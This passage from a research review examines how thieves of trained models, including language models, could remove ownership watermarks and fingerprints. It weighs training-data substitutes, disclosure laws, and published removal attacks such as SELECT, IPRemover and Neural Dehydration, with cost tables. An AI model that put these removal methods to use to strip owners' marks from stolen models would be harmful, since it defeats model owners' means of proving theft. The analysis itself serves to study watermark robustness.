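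The results depend heavily on what the public collection contains. When Morris and colleagues selected from AG News articles instead of Wikipedia passages, accuracy on AG News rose only from 79.2% to 81.8%, so most of the remaining difference from the full training set probably came from using 1,000 examples instead of 10,000. For film reviews, selecting from IMDB itself made a larger difference, raising accuracy from 64.8% to 75.6%. The worst match was film reviews used to replace encyclopedia entries. The resulting DBPedia classifier was 11.3% accurate, compared with about 7% for random guessing among the 14 classes.

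These figures may slightly overstate how well a thief would do, because the researchers used a validation set to choose the best of 100 training epochs and a thief would need another way to decide when to stop. Knowing exactly how the owner trained the model seems less important. SELECT still worked when the original and the copy used different optimisers, with perplexities of 2.0 to 2.7 across all combinations, compared with 3.4 to 3.8 for random selection.

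SELECT needs the base weights to calculate both the steps and the direction to match, so it can't be used against an owner who did the pretraining and never released the base model. It also approximates only fine-tuning data. A thief who has a clean base model can already train it on answers from the stolen model, and SELECT mainly helps the thief choose suitable inputs.

Morris and colleagues did not test watermarked models. If the owner planted triggers during fine-tuning, the difference between the two sets of weights includes the triggers' effect, so SELECT might favour documents that resemble them. Labelling those documents with the stolen model could then pass some of the watermark to the copy.

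### What private data cost

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training sets of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, with almost no time for thought, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. This comes to about $2.14 per thousand words. Even at this rate, every training set would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model, and GPT-4's would have cost 300 times as much.

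This is an estimate of what the labour was worth, but both developers and thieves pay almost nothing for most web text. The estimate is more relevant to private text that someone would have to write again, though it is far too low for expert work. The same method puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, whereas the publisher invested $32 million in its 15th edition, or about 80 cents a word.

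The two rates give a rough range for the cost of replacing private examples. The attack by Zhang and colleagues on planted fingerprints used 600 intact dialogues to repair the model. If each contained 200 words, writing them from scratch would cost about $260 at the lower rate and $96,000 at the higher one. At the same length, the 939,000 examples in the OLMo 2 post-training set would cost $400,000 to $150 million. Private examples can therefore make retraining very expensive but add much less to the cost of removal, which may need far fewer of them.

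In its February 2024 filing for a stock-market listing, the discussion site Reddit valued its recent data-licensing contracts at a total of $203 million over two to three years. Most Reddit posts are publicly visible, so much of this money buys permission and convenient access, and someone prepared to steal a model may not pay for either. Licences protect a watermark better when they cover material that the public cannot see. OpenAI says that it does not form partnerships only to obtain public data and that its partnerships may include access to private archives.

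Prices for other private data are harder to find. OpenAI mentions work by experienced professionals in its summary but doesn't give the number of examples or their cost. Developers rarely publish what they pay for preference data (records of which of two answers people prefer) or for reinforcement-learning environments (programs that set tasks for a model and check how well it performs them).

### When the inputs are enough

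A thief who wants to remove a watermark mainly needs inputs that exercise the skills the model should keep. The table applies this to the main kinds of training data. Its last column is mostly inferred from attacks on other models, because few removal experiments have used private data.

| Training data | Public substitutes | What the thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text and pictures | Open corpora | A sample of public data |
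| Licensed archives | Older books, open-access articles | Questions about the same subjects |
| Users' conversations | Public chat collections such as WildChat | Realistic prompts |
| Expert-written answers | Some public question sets | The questions without the answers |
| Preference data | Some public comparisons | Prompts, since the model's answers already reflect the preferences |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Public mathematics and coding tasks | The tasks, and sometimes a working environment |
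| Medical or industrial records | Often few or none | Unlabelled records of the same kind |

Expert labels add to the cost of training an equally good model from scratch but do little to prevent watermark removal. For example, a hospital might pay radiologists to label 100,000 scans. A competitor training its own classifier would need both the scans and the labels, but a thief who has stolen the hospital's classifier can use it to label new scans.

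Meta had also trained its chat model on preference data, but the copy in the Magpie experiment matched it in general conversation after training only on the chat model's answers.

Reinforcement-learning environments can be harder to replace. For mathematics problems, the questions are enough, and Barbero and colleagues extracted usable ones from a trained model. But a model that operates a company's software receives different inputs depending on its previous actions. A fixed list of prompts would cover those inputs poorly, so the thief might need a working copy of the software or a good simulation of it.

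If the stolen model was trained on a licensed archive, the thief could restore its fluency with web text, but the copy could still lose facts that appear only in the archive. The stolen model can generate text containing much of what it learned, provided the thief prompts it on the right subjects. A general test such as perplexity on web pages might not reveal the loss.

### What disclosure rules reveal

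The European Union and California require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but not the data themselves. The EU's AI Act has applied this requirement to general-purpose AI models, including those with open weights, since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains how much detail developers must give:

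- **Size:** they choose one of three ranges for each type of data. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000.
- **Public data:** they name large public datasets but do not have to give the exact mix.
- **Web pages:** they list the domains in the top 10% by amount of content collected. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains.
- **Private data:** they disclose little about licensed material, and they name other private datasets only if these are already publicly known.
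- **Other models:** they name any model that they modified and any models on the market that generated synthetic training data.

The last requirement may be the most useful to a thief, because a developer who fine-tuned another company's model has to identify that model. A clean copy of the base model makes several removal methods possible, including merging. SELECT also needs the base model.

Developers have often disclosed less than the template requests. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) counted 39 by early August. No developer had said which websites it crawled, and most named Common Crawl without saying which version they used. A thief would therefore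 have trouble reconstructing even the public part of the data exactly.

OpenAI's September summary for GPT-6 Astra likewise gives only categories of website, such as patent repositories and government resources. The Commission's wording leaves some room for dispute, because its main text asks for the leading domains in a "summarized narrative form", while a footnote says that the template requires a list of domain names. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the template as too vague. The organisation had proposed a weighted list of the top 5% of domains, or 100,000 domains, for each type of data. Such a list would have helped a thief assemble a much closer public substitute.

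The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Companies that break them risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. It may therefore obtain more detailed summaries, but the template does not require a list of individual works.

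California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since January 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics developers must cover, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the system used synthetic data. The law requires only a high-level summary and does not expressly call for a searchable list of works. It has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it under its Unfair Competition Law. *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and general.

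The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued California on 29 December 2025 to have the state's AI training-transparency law declared unconstitutional. xAI argues that the law compels speech and takes trade secrets, and that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticising the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals". An appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

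xAI's argument about rivals applies to thieves as well, since knowing the sources makes it easier to choose public substitutes. But the present summaries are probably too general to help much. They also leave out many of the models for which secrecy matters most. A hospital's scan classifier, for example, is neither a general-purpose model nor a generative system, so neither law requires a summary of its training data.

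### Models whose training data are public

A few developers publish far more than the law requires. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose developers may keep the training data private, from fully open ones, whose developers also release the data, code, training logs and intermediate versions. The developers of OLMo, a fully open family, published Dolma, the corpus they used to pretrain the first OLMo models.

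*Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a small, reproducible model for Brazilian Portuguese. Its openly licensed corpus contains about 20.1 billion tokens: 73% general web text, 24% legal and legislative documents, and 3% Wikipedia articles. The developers trained the model for about 42 billion tokens, or roughly two passes through the corpus.

For these models, the retraining baseline consists almost entirely of computation. If Manacá-1B has 1 billion weights, training it took about

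6 × 10⁹ × 42 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

At 10¹⁴ operations per second, this takes 700 hours on one graphics processor. The costs in the Magpie experiment imply a price of about $1.75 an hour, so retraining Manacá-1B would cost around $1,200. Someone who could run the published training code would have no reason to spend more than that on removing a watermark. At the same hourly price, a model with 7 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens would cost about $400,000.

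Fully open models would be a good way to test whether withholding the training corpus makes watermarks harder to remove. Researchers could watermark one and compare a thief who has the original corpus with another who has only a different public corpus. If both needed the same computation to remove the watermark and lost the same accuracy, withholding the corpus would have made no difference. The comparison would have to cover both planted triggers and watermarks added throughout pretraining.

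The owner of a fully open model usually permits copying and may want a watermark only to show where a copy came from. The training-order fingerprint of Kuditipudi and colleagues suits this purpose because it does not require the training data to be secret.

### Specialist data without a public counterpart

Withholding training data is most useful when the model was trained on records that nobody else can obtain, such as a manufacturer's years of sensor readings from its own machines or a hospital's scans of a rare disease. Public text about the same subject is a poor replacement. The medical articles in a corpus such as SciLaD may explain a disease, but they lack the layout, abbreviations and mistakes of patient records.

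Some specialist fields have large public collections. Nearly a quarter of Manacá-1B's corpus consists of legal and legislative documents, so a lawyer's private archive might be easier to replace than a factory's sensor data. But a thief may learn little about confidential contracts from public court decisions.

Evidence from mismatched data supports the owners of such records. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, film reviews were nearly useless as a replacement for encyclopedia entries. Chen and colleagues' ImageNet32 networks also lost more than 5 points of accuracy when watermarks were removed using pictures of unfamiliar classes. A larger mismatch could do more damage, particularly to rare classes that matter a lot to users.

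A thief may still be able to collect suitable inputs by using the stolen model. A rival hospital with a stolen scan classifier, for example, could save the unlabelled scans it feeds in, label them with the classifier, and later use them for fine-tuning or distillation. Privacy rules might prevent it from keeping the scans, and its equipment and patients might differ from the owner's. A thief who sells the model without using it would not have this source, nor would one who has to remove the watermark before putting the copy into service.

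Keeping the training data private may protect a trigger set, but it doesn't protect a message in the weights that a thief can scramble by reordering neurons.

No published experiment appears to have tested watermark removal on a specialist model whose training data have no public counterpart. The closest results come from everyday photographs, handwritten digits, traffic signs and general text. A direct test could use hospital scans and give different attackers synthetic images, public images from another medical field, unlabelled scans from a second hospital, or a small part of the original training set. Each attacker would have the same computing budget and try to remove the watermark without seeing the owner's test score. Researchers would then measure accuracy separately for common and rare diseases.

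## How data, computation and lost accuracy trade against one another

A thief who lacks one resource can often substitute another, for instance by using computing time on artificial images or by accepting a less accurate copy. To find out which resource determines how hard a watermark is to remove, an experiment has to vary one and hold the others fixed, but few experiments do this. Published results for image classifiers suggest that attacks that train a new model depend heavily on how many inputs the thief has. The best attacks on the stolen weights need far fewer inputs.

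### Testing which cost binds

A researcher can find out whether data or computing time limits an attack by repeating it twice, once with more images and the same computing time, and once with more computing time and the same images. The limiting resource is the one whose increase improves the copy. If neither increase helps, the thief needs a different attack.

To hold computation fixed while adding data, researchers have to fix the number of training steps. Many studies instead fix the number of passes through the data. Ten times as many images then take ten times as many steps, so the attacker gets both more data and more computation, and researchers cannot separate the effects of the two.

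### The thief's cost as a formula

Let n be the number of examples the thief acquires, p the price of each, h the hours of computing and q the price of an hour. Attack a then lowers accuracy by Lₐ(n, h) points, and each point is worth V to the thief. The cost of removal is

cost = min over a, n and h of [ p·n + q·h + V·Lₐ(n, h) ].

The minimum covers only attacks that bring the owner's score below the decision threshold.

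*SEW* (2026) compares types of attack in similar terms. It rates pruning as needing little data and training but losing much accuracy, while extraction, which trains a new model on the stolen model's outputs, preserves accuracy but needs data and training. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) uses a simpler measure and sets the thief's cost at c·k, where k is the amount of pruning. Each further unit of pruning weakens the watermark by less, so beyond some point the added cost exceeds the thief's gain. Because the game model has a single budget, however, it cannot be used to identify which resource is scarce.

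To find the value of one more example, let R(n) be the lowest cost of computing and lost accuracy for a thief who already has n examples:

R(n) = min over a and h of [ q·h + V·Lₐ(n, h) ].

The next example is worth R(n) − R(n + 1) to the thief, who should keep acquiring examples as long as this exceeds p, the price of one example. Because R(n) is the cost of the cheapest attack, more data can greatly help one attack and still be worth little to the thief if another attack remains cheaper.

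In *On the Vulnerabilities and Data-Free Removal of Watermarks in Batch Normalization Layers*, an attack using artificial pictures removed a watermark that survived fine-tuning on real ones, and it reduced accuracy less. Twenty parties jointly trained a network without sharing their data, and one of them then tried to remove the watermark. In a CIFAR-10 network with 89.6% accuracy, fine-tuning on that party's own pictures lowered accuracy to 79.7% and left 95% of the message bits readable. Resetting the batch-normalisation layers and retuning them on 1,600 artificial pictures kept accuracy at 87.6% and left 49% of the bits correct, which is no better than guessing.

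### Eleven watermarks on two tasks

Lukas and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of removal attacks. They tested seven trigger-set schemes, three that store a message in the weights or internal signals, and DAWN, which falsifies a small share of the answers from the owner's service. The unattacked models were 94.2% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 75.5% accurate on ImageNet. The thief had correct labels for at most a third of the data.

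| Type of attack | Thief's data | Running time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the inputs, for example by blurring them | None | Only while the copy is in use | Removed few watermarks |
| Modifying the stolen weights | A third of the training set | Much shorter than training a new model | Removed all eleven on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, but no single method removed all of them |
| Training a new model from random weights | The whole training set, without labels | Much longer than modifying the weights | Removed most watermarks |
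| Transfer learning: fine-tuning a public model on the stolen model's answers | The whole training set, without labels | About 40% of training from scratch on CIFAR-10 and 25% on ImageNet | Removed nearly all watermarks |
| Training a new model on pictures from another source | 1.7 million pictures from the Open Images collection | Longer than any other attack | Left almost all watermarks intact on CIFAR-10 and gave a poor model on ImageNet |

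With the best attack for each watermark, the thief lost less than 1 point of accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the loss was at most 2 points, except for the entangled watermark, where it was 3. These figures are optimistic for the thief, who knew the owner's scheme and the network's architecture and could choose settings with knowledge of the results.

A thief who does not know the watermarking scheme can combine attacks. Lukas and colleagues report that transfer learning followed by label smoothing removed all eleven watermarks on both tasks. Label smoothing fine-tunes the stolen copy on answers that give some probability to every class. They also report that transfer learning alone removed every watermark on CIFAR-10, although their detailed results show that DAWN survived it. This exception hardly matters when the weights are stolen because, as Zong and colleagues point out, a thief who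 runs the model can leave DAWN out.

For attacks that train a new model, Lukas and colleagues also varied the amount of unlabelled data. On CIFAR-10, a successful attack needed about 20,000 images when the new model started from random weights, but only about 5,000 with transfer learning from a public model. On ImageNet, both methods needed at least 500,000 images, or 39% of the training set. Transfer learning therefore reduced computation on both tasks, but reduced the data needed only on CIFAR-10, the easier one.

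On ImageNet, transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10, compared with $43 for training from scratch. The thief needs no labels, but even at one cent each, half a million images would cost $5,000, so data is the larger expense for this attack.

A better public model might reduce the number of pictures an attacker needs. Lukas and colleagues cite work in which a model pretrained on up to 300 million pictures learned ImageNet from as few as ten examples per class. But such a model would also make it easier to train a classifier honestly, which lowers the retraining baseline and gives people less reason to steal one.

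The data requirements also apply only to the attacks tested. To remove Uchida and colleagues' message by modifying the weights, Lukas and colleagues had to shift every filter away from the layer's average and then fine-tune on the thief's third of the data. Yan and colleagues later made the same kind of message unreadable by adding neurons, without any data or loss of accuracy. A lack of data therefore no longer prevents an attack on this watermark, at least if the owner does not undo the edits.

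### How much time the stolen weights save

Shafieinejad and colleagues compared two attacks that used the same unlabelled images. One trained a new network on the stolen model's outputs, and the other started from the stolen model's weights. The table shows their running times in minutes.

| Task and watermark | Owner's training | New network | Starting from the stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
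| CIFAR-10, pasted text | 166 | 244 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, added noise | 178 | 208 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, abstract images | 112 | 158 | 33 |
| CIFAR-100, abstract images | 203 | 177 | 10 |

The paper describes the second attack as up to seventeen times faster than the first, a figure that comes from the last row. The attack was about twenty times faster than the owner's training in that row and three to nine times faster in the others.

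Both attacks reached the same accuracy, so the difference in time measures the value of the stolen weights when data is fixed. The weights saved 167 minutes, which is worth about $1.20 at the $0.43 an hour that Lukas and colleagues give for their graphics processor. A real thief would probably save somewhat less, because they could not see the trigger score.

### From 2% to 33% of the training set

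Lu and colleagues tested extraction and their own attack, *Neural Dehydration*, with increasing amounts of CIFAR-10 data. *Neural Dehydration* reconstructs the triggers and makes the stolen network unlearn them. The table shows the copy's accuracy, and "detected" means the trigger score stayed above the threshold.

| Watermark and original accuracy | Attack | 1,000 pictures (2%) | 2,500 (5%) | 5,000 (10%) | 16,667 (33%) |
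|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise, 94.1% | Extraction | 46.5% | 62.1%, detected | 72.4% | 86.3%, detected |
| Added noise | *Neural Dehydration* | 93.1% | 93.3% | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| White squares, 94.0% | Extraction | 48.8%, detected | 58.7%, detected | 70.1% | 81.8%, detected |
| White squares | *Neural Dehydration* | 93.3% | 93.1% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Adversarial pictures, 93.0% | Extraction | 48.0% | 63.5% | 71.8% | 86.7% |
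| Adversarial pictures | *Neural Dehydration* | 88.1% | 90.4% | 91.2% | 92.8%, detected |

Extraction's accuracy rose from about 47% to between 82% and 87%. *Neural Dehydration* already kept 88% to 93% accuracy with 1,000 pictures, so a thief who could use its method would have little reason to collect more, except against the adversarial-picture watermark.

Two watermarks survived extraction with 33% of the training data, and the attack would have been a poor one even if it had removed them. Chen and colleagues trained an unwatermarked CIFAR-10 network to 87.4% accuracy on 10,000 labelled pictures, so a thief with 16,667 pictures gains little from extraction unless labels are expensive.

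More data did not always help removal. Under *Neural Dehydration*, the share of adversarial-picture triggers that still worked rose from about 12% with 1,000 pictures to 22% with 16,667, just above the threshold of 21%. The owner's chosen answers to these triggers are the correct ones, so a more accurate network probably gives more of them. A thief could in principle avoid this by leaving some pictures out, but wouldn't know to do so without the trigger score.

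Lu and colleagues also combined transfer learning with label smoothing, but reached only 66% to 67% accuracy with 5,000 pictures. Lukas and colleagues needed about 5,000 pictures for transfer learning to come within 5 points of the original model's accuracy. Differences in the pretrained network, picture size or training settings might explain the gap. Because the results differ, no one can give a single number of pictures that extraction requires.

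The experiment probably also varied computation. In their main tests, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned for ten passes through the data. If they kept the number of passes fixed here, the thief with 33% of the training set trained for many more steps than the thief with 2%, so some of extraction's improvement may come from longer training. The results of *Neural Dehydration* changed so little for two of the watermarks that neither data nor computation can have limited the attack there.

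### Whether extraction lacked training data or inputs

Extraction with 1,000 pictures gives the student model very few of the stolen model's outputs to train on. *IPRemover*, the attack by Zong and colleagues, uses 50,000 artificial pictures instead, and its copies reached about 83% accuracy in the MetaFinger test without any real pictures. Two of the watermarks that Zong and colleagues attacked are of the same types as those in the experiments of Lu and colleagues, so these results can be compared more closely.

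| Watermark | Extraction with 16,667 real pictures | *IPRemover* with no real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Entangled watermark (white squares) | 81.8%, from an original 94.0%; detected | 83.7%, from an original 92.2%; not detected |
| Adversarial pictures | 86.7%, from an original 93.0%; not detected | 85.2%, from an original 93.3%; not detected |

The artificial pictures were about as useful as a third of the real training set. This suggests that the main limit on extraction with 1,000 pictures was the number of inputs, and a thief can make more with enough computing time.

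The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups used different networks, training methods and thresholds. For the entangled watermark, 5.2% of the triggers still worked in the *IPRemover* copy. Zong and colleagues set the threshold at 10%, but under the 4.5% threshold that Lu and colleagues used, the owner would have recognised the copy. A direct test would run the same extraction attack with 1,000 real pictures, with 50,000 artificial ones and with both together.

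The kind of input also affects whether the owner recognises the copy. In the MetaFinger test, the copy that Zong and colleagues distilled on CIFAR-100 pictures was more accurate than any *IPRemover* copy, but it never escaped detection. MetaFinger is a fingerprint rather than a watermark, but almost all watermarks also survived on CIFAR-10 when Lukas and colleagues used Open Images pictures. Having plenty of inputs can therefore make a copy accurate without preventing the owner from detecting it.

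### What one more picture is worth

The MetaFinger experiments also show that each additional real picture helps the thief less. The first 500 raised the accuracy of the *IPRemover* copy by 1.61 points, or 0.0032 points per picture. The next 2,000 added 2.81 points, or 0.0014 per picture.

If a point of accuracy is worth $1,000 to the thief, each of the first 500 pictures is worth $3.22 on average, and each of the next 2,000 is worth $1.41. At $2 per picture, the thief should buy only the first 500, paying $1,000 for an improvement worth $1,610. The next 2,000 would cost $4,000 and add only $2,810. At $1 per picture, the thief should buy all 2,500.

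The second step is unusually close to a proper test of whether a lack of data limits the thief. Zong and colleagues repeated the 500 pictures 100 times and the 2,500 pictures 20 times, so in both cases the thief trained on 50,000 copies of real pictures along with the artificial ones. If the number of passes was also the same, the thief did the same amount of training in both cases, and the 2.81 points came from having more distinct pictures. The first step is a less clear test, because adding the repeated pictures doubled the size of the training set.

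The same calculation for the adversarial-picture watermark in the experiments of Lu and colleagues shows how much the value of data depends on the attack:

| Attack | Increase in real pictures | Accuracy gained per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 1,000 to 2,500 | 10.3 points |
| Extraction | 2,500 to 5,000 | 3.3 points |
| Extraction | 5,000 to 16,667 | 1.3 points |
| *Neural Dehydration* | 1,000 to 2,500 | 1.5 points |
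| *Neural Dehydration* | 2,500 to 5,000 | 0.3 points |
| *IPRemover* (MetaFinger test) | 0 to 500 | 3.2 points |
| *IPRemover* (MetaFinger test) | 500 to 2,500 | 1.4 points |

A thief who has 1,000 pictures gains less from more data than extraction alone suggests. With extraction, 1,000 more pictures raise the copy's accuracy by 10 points. But the attack in *Neural Dehydration* already gives this thief a copy with 88.1% accuracy, and extra pictures improve it by only 1.5 points per 1,000.

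### How the accuracy limit changes the verdict

Studies of removal usually use a fixed limit on lost accuracy instead of the price V. They ignore losses up to the limit and treat any larger loss as failure. The 5-point rule of Lukas and colleagues and the 90% rule of Lu and colleagues allow the same loss for a model with 50% accuracy. The 90% rule allows a larger loss for more accurate models, such as 9.4 points for a model with 94% accuracy.

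The following attacks used no data, and in each case the owner's test did not detect the copy.

| Attack and watermark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Minimum under the 5-point rule | Minimum under the 90% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *IPRemover*, entangled, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 82.9% |
| *IPRemover*, adversarial pictures, CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 85.2% | 88.3% | 84.0% |
| *IPRemover*, CosWM, CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 75.2% | 77.4% | 74.2% |
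| *IPRemover*, entangled, traffic signs | 96.7% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 87.0% |
| *IPRemover*, adversarial pictures, traffic signs | 97.0% | 90.5% | 92.0% | 87.3% |
| *Neural Dehydration*, added noise, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 84.7% |

All six fail the first rule and pass the second. The choice of rule can also determine whether data appears to be the limiting factor. In the MetaFinger test, the original model had 90.9% accuracy. Under the 5-point rule, *IPRemover* fails with no real pictures and with 500 but succeeds with 2,500, so the thief seems to be limited by data. Under the 90% rule, it succeeds with no real pictures, so having 2,500 seems to give the thief no advantage.

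Neither rule suits every thief, because the acceptable loss of accuracy depends on what the copy is for and on what model the thief could train instead. Studies would be more useful if they reported accuracy for several amounts of data, so that readers could apply their own limit on the loss.

### Combinations that nobody has tested

No published removal study appears to vary data and computation independently over a wide range. Chen and colleagues trained until accuracy stopped rising, so their results do not show how few hours of training would have been enough. This gap matters most for large language models, where computation is expensive enough to be an obstacle.

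Each experiment on language models varies only some of the factors needed to measure this trade-off. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of mismatched dialogues from 100 to 300. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) varied the length of fine-tuning. It used models that process each token with only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and watermarked them by training secret experts to favour certain tokens. Before any attack, the owner recognised an average of 92.5% of marked texts across eight models, at a false alarm rate of 1%. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, this fell to between 60% and 66% in the models tested. Longer fine-tuning normally uses more text as well as more computation, so the result does not show which weakened the watermark.

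A suitable experiment could give the thief 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens of clean text, and train on each amount for a total of 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens, repeating the text as needed. For a model with 7 billion weights, the nine runs would take about 390 hours in total on a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. At $1.75 an hour, that is about $680 for each watermark and attack. The thief would have to choose the settings without seeing the owner's score. Researchers would also need to repeat the runs with private and public text.
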